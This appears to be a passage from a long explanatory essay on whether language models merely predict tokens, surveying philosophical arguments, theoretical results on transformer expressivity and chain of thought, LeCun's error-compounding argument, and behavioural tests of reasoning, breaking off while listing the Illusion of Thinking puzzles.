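A similar argument concerns the word "reasoning". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule that turns a limited stretch of text into probabilities for the next token. On this view, the model has no explicit logical mechanism, and output that looks like reasoning reflects learned statistical regularities. The paper concludes that models are statistical pattern-matchers and that their output is not guaranteed to be consistent.

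Language models can't guarantee that their reasoning is consistent. But calling a model "a fixed rule from text to probabilities" doesn't settle how well it reasons, because the description leaves open what the rule is. Suppose one rule gives high probability only to valid next steps in a proof, and another gives it to any step that sounds mathematical. Both are Markov kernels, but only the first would be useful to a mathematician. People can't guarantee the consistency of their reasoning either, which is why mathematicians check one another's proofs and some now use the proof assistant Lean.

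*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is about abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for what has been observed. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a rash is reasoning this way. The paper argues that language models only appear to do it, because they learned from text in which people were reasoning. They can suggest plausible explanations but cannot verify them.

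That objection is partly about what surrounds the model. If a harness runs the model's code and returns an error, the model's suggestion has been checked, even if critics would credit the program rather than the model. But no program can look up the right answer for a diagnosis, so the paper's advice to assess the output critically is good for the cases it mostly covers.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion from similar facts. It accepts that models imitate people thinking aloud, and that their reasoning lacks common sense and breaks easily. But a model can solve problems by writing out a line of thought, testing it and trying again, and the paper counts this as a form of reasoning. It recommends dropping the parrot metaphor, though it considers the metaphor apt for earlier models. The two sides disagree more about whether "reasoning" means a result or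 a particular process than about what the models do. McDermott and Hofstadter disagreed in the same way about "thinking" in the case of Deep Blue.

### The redescription fallacy

Many of these arguments move from a simple description of a system to a limit on its abilities. Millière and Buckner reject this step as the redescription fallacy. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only a collection of firing neurons.

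They also say that, for the inference to be valid, the critic needs evidence that a system fitting the simpler description is inherently incapable of the thing in question. Critics have sometimes met this condition. Weizenbaum did so with his complete account of ELIZA's rules, and Chomsky with his argument about nested clauses, which applied to systems with a fixed number of states. Calling a system a "next-token predictor" isn't enough by itself, because the phrase covers every system that produces probabilities for tokens, however it arrives at them. A critic could try to meet the condition by adding details of the network's design, and mathematicians have proved some limits that follow from such details.

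This reply doesn't show that a model has the capability in question, just as the fact that hammers and strings can produce harmony doesn't show that a particular piano is in tune. If someone says that Claude can't understand chemistry because it only predicts tokens, the redescription fallacy is a good reason to reject the argument, but not a reason to think that Claude understands chemistry.

Millière and Buckner take the deflationary view as their null hypothesis, the assumption that evidence has to overturn. Their version comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that converses exactly like an adult. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it, and it looks up the right one. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent, so they think intelligence depends on how a system produces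 its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

Nobody could build Blockhead for whole conversations. If English carries about one bit of information per letter, which is within Shannon's range, there are roughly 2^400, or 10^120, plausible passages of 400 letters. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a reply to each. But a real model could act like Blockhead on questions that resemble its training data. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks memorised the labels of very large sets of randomly labelled examples, where there was no rule to learn. They argue that language models also blend learned patterns flexibly into new text, and so do more than Blockhead. Showing this requires evidence for each ability, since the same model may have memorised one answer and worked out another.

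Blockhead is also a useful check on the parrot argument. By definition, it performs perfectly and understands nothing, so anyone who accepts the example accepts that we can judge whether a system understands without learning anything about how well it performs.

### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave a more positive argument in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. He asked listeners to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal who committed the crime, and the text stops just before the name, so predicting the next word means identifying the criminal. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts that word, the better it must understand the book.

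The example shows that the objective of predicting the next token has no obvious ceiling. The next token can be the answer to a sum or the outcome of an experiment, and predicting those reliably would require knowing arithmetic or physics. The task sounds simple because we think of easy cases, such as the word after "salt and". Understanding a subject would help a model predict text about it, as it helped Shannon's volunteers.

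It doesn't show that any model has that understanding, partly because training gives little reward for solving the mystery. Suppose that the novel has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects, each with a one-token name. A model that identifies the suspects but can't tell which one is guilty has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6, on the culprit's name. Over the whole book, that raises the average loss by only 0.000016. A model could therefore be excellent at predicting novels while still guessing who the culprit is in each one.

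A model could also name the culprit correctly without reasoning from the clues. The culprit in a detective novel is often someone the reader had little reason to suspect, so a model could learn to pick a minor character. Or it may have read a review that gives away the ending. To use Sutskever's example as evidence, a tester would need new novels whose endings follow from the clues rather than from genre conventions. The argument is about what perfect prediction would require, so experiments would have to establish how close a model has come.

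### Levels of optimisation

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that calling a language model a "next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped the system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human beings to survive and reproduce, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, even indirectly, and a monk can choose celibacy. Similarly, prediction shaped a language model's weights, but the computation they carry out may look nothing like working out which word usually comes next.

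Alexander then argues at a second level of explanation, using the theory of predictive coding. It holds that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. On this view, a child learns addition partly because only addition lets the child correctly predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, people are next-sense-datum predictors in roughly the sense that Claude is a next-token predictor. He concludes that no level of explanation supports the contrast between humans who really think and AIs that merely predict.

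But predictive coding is contested. Piotr Litwin and Marcin Miłkowski argued in *Unification by Fiat* (2020) that presenting it as a single account of perception, action and thought was premature, because its explanations are neither general nor systematic enough. Even if the theory is true, the brain and a language model predict different things. Alexander himself says the parallel is close but not exact. A child who reaches for a cup affects what she sees next, but a model's predictions during pretraining can't change the text it reads.

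Alexander's claim that people are predictors too depends on predictive coding, but his main point does not. Evolution is enough to show that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that does many others. But evolution has also left traces in us, which makes the comparison less comfortable for defenders of language models. Our liking for sugar suited ancestors who rarely found much of it, and it now damages our teeth. Alexander allows that each system's history may give it particular strengths and weaknesses. A training objective could therefore help us guess where a model will go wrong, even if it sets no fixed limit on what the model can do.

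Bender has responded to other writers' suggestion that people are parrots too. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she agrees that we reuse phrases learned from others, but says we do so because they mean something to us and we want to communicate. This is a reasonable reply to someone who says there is no difference between a person and a model. It doesn't address Alexander's point about ability, because a system with no wish to communicate could still do the sum correctly.

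### What makes something "just" a predictor

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give a different argument against saying that a language model "just" predicts tokens. They point out that we could go a level lower and say it just multiplies and adds numbers, yet almost nobody calls language models just number crunchers. They think this is because engineers adjusted the number crunching for a purpose, to predict tokens. But post-training then adjusted the same system to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning, they argue, it is more than a token predictor.

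They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Once children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts, and although many people use it as a lubricant, there is little sign that the company changed the formula for that purpose. They conclude that WD-40 is still just a water displacer, but that language models are like Play-Doh, because developers optimised them for their new use.

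This is a sensible way to decide what to call something. But the authors also say that WD-40 lubricates well. If something can be just a water displacer and still lubricate well, then being "just a next-token predictor" doesn't rule out doing other things well. The WD-40 example undermines the critics' use of "just" more thoroughly than the conclusion about Play-Doh does, because it would apply even to a model with no post-training.

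They also argue that token prediction can't explain why a model trained to answer questions about baseball knows about pitchers and not about whisking eggs, since a model trained to give baking advice predicts tokens too. To explain the difference, they say, we need to know what relations between tokens each model has learned. They compare describing models only as token predictors to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only things that natural selection acts on. Biologists found that they also had to explain how genes work together in a genome and how whole organisms interact with their environment.

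A defender of the simple description could reply that the baseball model learned from text about baseball. That explains the difference in subject well enough, but it doesn't explain how the model handles a question that its training text never answered. To explain that, we would need to look at what the model learned. The paper's contrast between language models and a system that predicts each token from the previous one alone is less convincing. Few people who call Claude a next-token predictor mean such a system, because the usual definition already bases each prediction on all the text so far.

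The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, like Lin, accepts the description but avoids the mistake by denying that it sets a limit on performance. He calls next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about what a language model does, so Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote him as a supporter of the view they oppose. But in the same passage he says that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

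### Deflationism and inflationism

The remaining dispute is over whether descriptions of language models in mental terms, such as "it knows the answer", are ever accurate or appropriate. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use "inflationism" for the view that at least some are and "deflationism" for the view that none are. They examine two strategies that deflationists use to explain away the appearance of a mind, and find neither decisive.

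The first, which they call the robustness strategy, starts from fragile behaviour. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the questions. Similarly, if a model has an ability, it should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough. When a model fails at one of them, we should be less confident that it has the ability, because memorisation or some other shortcut may better explain its successes.

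Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle, but they point out that a failure can have other causes. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". It then has no direct access to the letters, so it can miscount them even if it is able to count. People also fail in predictable ways without lacking the relevant ability. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Smaller or earlier language models often made the same mistake.

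Explanations that excuse a model's failures also need testing. If every failure counts as a problem of performance and every success as a sign of ability, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. Tokenization is a good explanation for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" because it can be tested. If it is correct, a model that can count should do better when each letter is a separate token. An explanation that leads to no such prediction should be given little weight.

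The second is the etiological strategy, which appeals to how the behaviour arose. A deflationist might say that a model writes "I'm worried about that" because its training text contains many sentences like it, so we don't need to suppose that the model is worried. If a stranger writes to you about their worries, the letter is good evidence that they are worried, since few other things produce such letters. But training on human text would produce similar sentences whether or not the model had any inner life, so the same words from a model are much weaker evidence.

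Weakening the evidence that a model has a mind is not evidence that it lacks one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that both deflationist strategies tend to assume what they set out to prove. To conclude that a model has no beliefs because it learned from text, a deflationist must already hold that learning from text can't produce beliefs, which is what the inflationist denies. A model could have learned from text and also have beliefs. A person's knowledge of French comes from lessons and vocabulary lists, and nobody thinks this makes it an illusion.

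The strategy also has little bearing on performance. A sentence about worry is at best fallible evidence of worry. But a correct proof is still correct if a model produced it by imitating mathematicians, and the proof checker Lean will accept it.

The remaining disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, think we should treat a system that seems coherent and knowledgeable as having some kind of mind until we find a reason not to. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who wrote that we would credit a lifelong pen-pal with a mind without ever seeing him, and that it would be arbitrary to change our view merely because he turned out to be a machine. Bender and Inie put the burden on those who attribute a mind to the system. They quote a 1976 warning by McDermott, who would later defend Deep Blue, that programmers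 who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" mislead themselves about what it does. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

McDermott's test suits claims about ability particularly well, because it requires evidence that doesn't depend on the name. It is harder to apply to claims about minds, since people don't agree on what the evidence would be. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues deal with this by setting a lower standard for some words than for others. They think we can often say a model knows or believes something, if we mean only that this describes and predicts its behaviour well, but that we should be much more cautious about saying it is conscious. Bender and Inie would object even to saying that a model knows or believes something, although the two sides could agree on every answer the model gave.

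## What mathematical theory says a next-token predictor can do

We can describe any source of text, human or machine, as a next-token predictor. This follows from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into a product:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given all the tokens before it. Suppose 60 per cent of someone's replies begin with "It", and "rained" comes next in half of those. Then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, of the replies begin "It rained". The same multiplication works for texts of any length by any author, so for every possible writer there is a next-token predictor that would produce the same texts equally often. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.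 The term "next-token predictor" applies to a lookup table as well as to a mathematician who never makes a mistake.

The chain rule gives no method for computing the conditional probabilities, and some are much harder to compute than others. Suppose someone picks two large prime numbers at random and multiplies them. If a text lists the primes and then the product, a predictor only has to multiply. If the same three numbers appear with the product first, the predictor has to find the primes from the product, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Any limit on language models must therefore come from how much computation they can do for each token, or from what they learn in training.

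### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position, a step called attention, and then does a small calculation at each position separately. Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so it goes through the same number of stages to produce a token whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or an open problem in mathematics.

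Computer scientists describe what a transformer can do using a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, within limits, and their components can take majority votes. They can add, multiply and sort, because those tasks break down into parts that can be done at the same time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal cite their earlier result that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought support the same conclusion.

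To work out where five cups in a row end up after a long list of swaps, you would normally go through the swaps in order. A network can use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Each extra round doubles the length of the list it can handle, but some lists will still be too long for a network with a fixed number of layers. Most computer scientists think no shortcut avoids this limit, although nobody has proved it. The same is true of working out whether a route exists between two places in a town of one-way streets.

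This limit comes from the design of the network, but it applies only when input length has no cap. A large enough transformer could always give the right answer in one pass for lists of up to 20 swaps, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether Claude will get 20 swaps right.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought changes what the model can compute because the software runs the whole network again for every token the model writes. In the cups problem, the model can write the new arrangement after each swap. Each arrangement depends only on the previous one and a single swap, so a shallow network can compute it.

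Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, along with the number of steps when n is 1,000.

| Written steps | When n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more, and probably not the one-way streets |
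| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | The cups, and any other problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading |
| Any fixed power of n | A million for n², a billion for n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

"Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and computer scientists often use it as a rough standard for what is practical. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result in the last row by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. A program that takes t steps therefore needs about t tokens.

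The proof uses a slightly idealised transformer with weights chosen for the purpose, and doesn't show that training would find such weights. A question of 1,000 tokens could also take a billion tokens of working, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model so many times is probably impractical.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that a slightly longer chain of thought always makes some new problems solvable, as long as the chain is at least as long as the input. For example, some problems can be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in n, where n is the input's length. Earlier results had implied only that t⁹ steps are more powerful than t. The proof adds filler symbols to the input, which makes a given number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If n and n^1.01 steps were equally powerful, this padding would extend the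 equality to larger and larger numbers of steps, until it contradicted the earlier result.

The theorem guarantees that some problems benefit, but not that any given problem does. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers know the minimum chain length for few particular tasks. In one idealised kind of transformer, multiplication needs a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. The paper also cites a study of maths and science questions in which longer chains were associated with lower accuracy. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about the best possible weights. The association may also arise because models write more when questions are harder.

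Real models do lose accuracy when they can't write out their working. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When researchers trained a model with 6 billion weights to answer without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent.

### Learning from worked examples

Most of the computation can happen across the written steps, even if the network is extremely simple. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which score each possible next token by adding up weighted inputs. A linear predictor can't even compute "exclusive or" in one step, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

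One intermediate token solves the problem. Given inputs x and y, the predictor first writes a token z, which is 1 if x + y is more than 1.5 and 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if x + y − 2z is more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If both inputs are 1, then z is 1 and x + y − 2z is 0, so the predictor correctly answers 0. If only one input is 1, then z is 0 and x + y − 2z is 1, so it answers 1. Each step is linear except for the choice of a definite token, and that choice makes the two steps together more powerful than one.

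Malach proved that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. He also trained a simple network with 775 million weights and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. The network did about as well as Goat, a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

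However, the training texts have to spell out the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens needed the "length complexity" of a task, and accepts that providing them is often impractical. Much human writing omits these steps, and for an open problem nobody knows them. His theorem is a strong argument against the idea that next-token training can teach only shallow patterns, but it doesn't explain how a model could discover a method that nobody had written down.

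### Do errors compound?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was then at New York University and Meta, gave the best-known mathematical argument against language models. In his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, lets e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

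P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent raises the chance for 1,000 tokens to 37 per cent, but for 10,000 tokens it is about one in 22,000. LeCun concluded that next-token predictors are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

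The arithmetic is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. When LeCun used the formula again in September 2025, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

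The error rate is unlikely to be the same for every token, because most tokens in an answer are easy to predict once its content is settled. Suppose that only 20 of an answer's 1,000 tokens involve a decision, each with a 1 per cent risk of error, and that the rest are certain to be right. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument, separating tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text.

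Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent makes an even bigger difference. Miranda suggests a model in which a system is either on track or off track, and can return to being on track after a slip. Suppose a system on track has a 1 per cent chance of slipping with each token, and a system off track has a 5 per cent chance of recovering. As the text gets longer, the chance of being on track levels off at 0.05 / (0.01 + 0.05), or 83 per cent. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test on real systems, and the 5 per cent is only an illustration. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points to the most familiar form of recovery, in which a language model writes a wrong answer in its working and then corrects it.

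LeCun could reply that a slip the model can still correct does not count as an error under his definition, because a correct answer is still possible. The formula would then hold, but e would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, than the rate of visible mistakes. We would have to measure e before concluding that next-token predictors are doomed.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a newer theory in which errors still compound. The theory assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. This is reasonable for a finished text in which every token counts, such as a poem with a required rhyme scheme, but much less so for a chain of thought, where readers care only about the final answer.

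Some systems behave roughly as the formula predicts. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes tests of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on tasks that chained several simple operations together. Each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. The formula fits much less well when something checks the output along the way. For example, if a model writes a proof in Lean, software can check each step and have the model rewrite any that fail.

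LeCun's wider view of language models doesn't depend on this formula. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he still treated them as essentially a dead end and called the expectation that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants systems that learn from images, video and other data about the world. This wider view needs separate evidence, since errors in long texts provide little support for it.

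### A task on which next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the compounding argument leaves out a more basic problem. If a model predicts nearly every next token correctly, software can check its output and back up after a mistake. But this doesn't help if training failed to produce an accurate predictor, and they found a simple task where training fails in this way.

The task is to find a path through a star-shaped network, in which several arms lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path. Suppose the links are 7→12, 12→40, 7→31 and 31→5, the start is 7 and the goal is 5. The answer is 7, 31, 5. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, since only one link leads into each point.

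During training, the model is given the correct beginning of the answer before it predicts each token, a practice called teacher forcing. Once it has 7 and 31, it can find the 5 by looking up the link that starts at 31. On a longer arm, it can predict every point except the first one after the start with the same kind of lookup, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first point after the start requires planning. To predict it, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and a single token provides very little training signal for learning this.

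Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a model with a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The models learned the training examples perfectly. On new networks of the same shape, they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right about 20 per cent of the time with five arms. When the researchers supplied the first point of a wrong arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as the explanation predicts.

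They also changed the training to see whether the failure would persist. When the models wrote the path backwards, from goal to start, even small models with no pretraining learned the task. They then restored the usual order but hid the correct beginning of the answer, so the models had to predict all the points from the list of links alone. This worked on some of the easier networks, but on most networks the models couldn't learn even the training examples. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeated the basic experiment with networks of various sizes, and next-token training again did no better than chance.

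The usual next-token objective can fail on an easy problem, even with plenty of examples. How often this happens with ordinary text is much less certain. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a plot without learning to plan one, but admit that this would be hard to test. Their result doesn't contradict Malach's theorem, because their training examples leave out the intermediate steps that would help. If each answer began with the path written backwards, every token would be easy to predict.

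One proposed remedy is to train the model to predict several future tokens at once. After training, it still generates text one token at a time, but its training objective is no longer quite next-token prediction. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) uses the star-shaped task to test such methods, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applies the idea to the wider problem of shortcuts.

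### Outperforming the training data

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that a system trained to imitate people need not be limited to their abilities, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, doctors can record the symptoms of patients with a new disease that none of them understands, but to predict the next symptom reliably, a model would have to learn something about how the disease works.

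Like Sutskever's detective novel, the example shows only that the objective does not limit how capable a model can become. The objective would also reward a model for factoring large numbers into primes, but there is little reason to expect that training on more examples would teach it how.

There is better evidence for a more modest way of doing better than the sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied models that learn chess from the games of weak players. Suppose that in some position the players choose the best move 40 per cent of the time, and each of three bad moves 20 per cent of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly can use them in different ways:

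- If it samples moves as often as the players chose them, it is right 40 per cent of the time.
- At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, it is right 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) of the time, or about 57 per cent.
- If it always takes the most likely move, it is right every time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that samples moves at their original frequencies can't beat the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model favor its most likely moves, can let it beat that player without changing what it has learned. Always taking the most likely move works like a vote among the players, in which the votes for bad moves are split because the players make different errors.

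Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on transcripts of human chess games from Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions in which the lower temperature avoided a serious blunder. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. They think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, so a vote has fewer scattered errors to remove. The data on common positions support this.

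Lowering the temperature fails when most players make the same mistake. If 40 per cent of players find the best move and the other 60 per cent all choose the same bad one, a model that always takes the most likely move will choose the bad one every time. At a temperature of 0.5 it finds the best move about 31 per cent of the time, less often than the players do. Similarly, if a language model has learned a popular misconception, a lower temperature will make it repeat the misconception more consistently.

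Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. A majority vote among experts can't pick a move that none of them considers. But removing errors at every step can produce a complete solution that none of the sources could. Suppose many students each get any given step of a calculation right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are scattered. A student's chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 0.003 per cent, while a model that takes the most common answer at each step would get all 100 right.

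Voting is only one way a model can surpass its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it skill denoising and describes two others. In skill selection, a model draws on different experts for the questions each is good at, and in skill generalization it goes beyond what any of them demonstrated. In experiments with simulated experts who had different areas of knowledge, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped.

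### What a model could represent and what training finds

Limits such as TC⁰ apply to a transformer however it is trained. The positive results are harder to use because most show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes this gap for the star-shaped task. Researchers had already shown that standard transformers can represent a solution, but whether ordinary next-token training could find one was still an open question when the paper appeared.

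The task also shows why success in one order doesn't guarantee success in another. A model that writes the path backwards has to find only one link for each token, but a model that writes it forwards has to trace the whole arm in one pass before it writes the first point. The two orders are equivalent under the chain rule, but they require different computations and give the model different guidance during training.

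*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds a similar gap for compounding errors. If a model can represent the true distribution exactly, next-token training can keep errors from growing with the length of the text. Real models can only approximate the distribution of human text. The data still contain enough information to prevent this growth, but the paper proves that efficient training methods can reduce it only up to a limit. A better method could improve on ordinary next-token training within that limit.

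## Behavioural tests of pattern-matching against reasoning

Researchers can rarely prove mathematically which method a particular model has learned, so they use tasks on which different methods would lead to different scores. In most of these tests, they take a task that models do well, keep its logic, and change its wording or make it less familiar. A model that works out its answers should do about as well as before, while one that depends on having seen similar text should do worse.

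Psychologists had already run this kind of test on people. In a puzzle devised by Peter Wason, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose only the cards that must be turned over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but usually only about one person in ten gets it right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version about beer and the legal drinking age, and about three-quarters solved it. Familiarity helped, but researchers did not conclude that the students couldn't reason. Psychologists still disagree about whether the two versions pose the same problem, and this doubt applies to many of the tests below.

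*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) defines the design mathematically. A model is approximately invariant if no change that preserves a prompt's logic shifts the model's next-token probabilities by more than a small amount. For example, if the probabilities of "yes" and "no" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is 0.2. Testers also measure accuracy, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly invariant. Højer cites failures of invariance as evidence that language models don't reason, though by that standard the Florida students didn't reason either.

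### Ciphers, number bases and kiwis

The best-known early tests date from 2023 and 2024, and the models in them are now obsolete. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". The decoding steps are the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and only 13 per cent when they were unlikely sequences of words.

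A program that looked up each letter would have done equally well on both. But a system that could not decode the cipher at all would have scored about zero on both, so GPT-4 was apparently combining some decoding with a preference for ordinary sentences. Such a preference can be sensible when the decoding is unreliable, and people use a similar one to read bad handwriting. Suppose the letters favour an odd word over an ordinary one by three to one, but the ordinary word is ten times as common in that place. The ordinary word is then the better guess, by ten to three.

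The team repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. o1 did far better than earlier models, particularly on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Likelihood still affected its accuracy, but less than before. On the ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. Knowing the original training objective helped the team predict where o1 would make mistakes, even though o1 had since had a good deal of other training.

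*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules, such as addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 14 + 27 is 42, because 4 + 7 makes one nine with two left over. GPT-4 was almost always right about two-digit sums in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked it simpler questions, such as which number comes after a given one. Across 11 kinds of task, models usually did worse on the unfamiliar version but better than chance. This suggests that they had learned something about addition in general and something more specific to base 10, much as most people know by heart that 4 + 7 is 11.

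In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school maths problems from the GSM8K test into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. Many models lost some accuracy when only the numbers changed, though the strongest lost very little. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added an irrelevant clause, by up to 65 per cent, and by 17.5 per cent for o1-preview, an early version of o1. For example, one problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked over three days and mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

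Subtracting the small kiwis is a bad mistake, and "pattern-matching" describes it well, because school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't use. But this convention also misleads schoolchildren. We would need to know how many children or adults subtract the kiwis to tell whether the models were unusually likely to make this mistake.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely discussed of these tests came from another Apple team that included Mirzadeh. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

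- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping, without moving backwards.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
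- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

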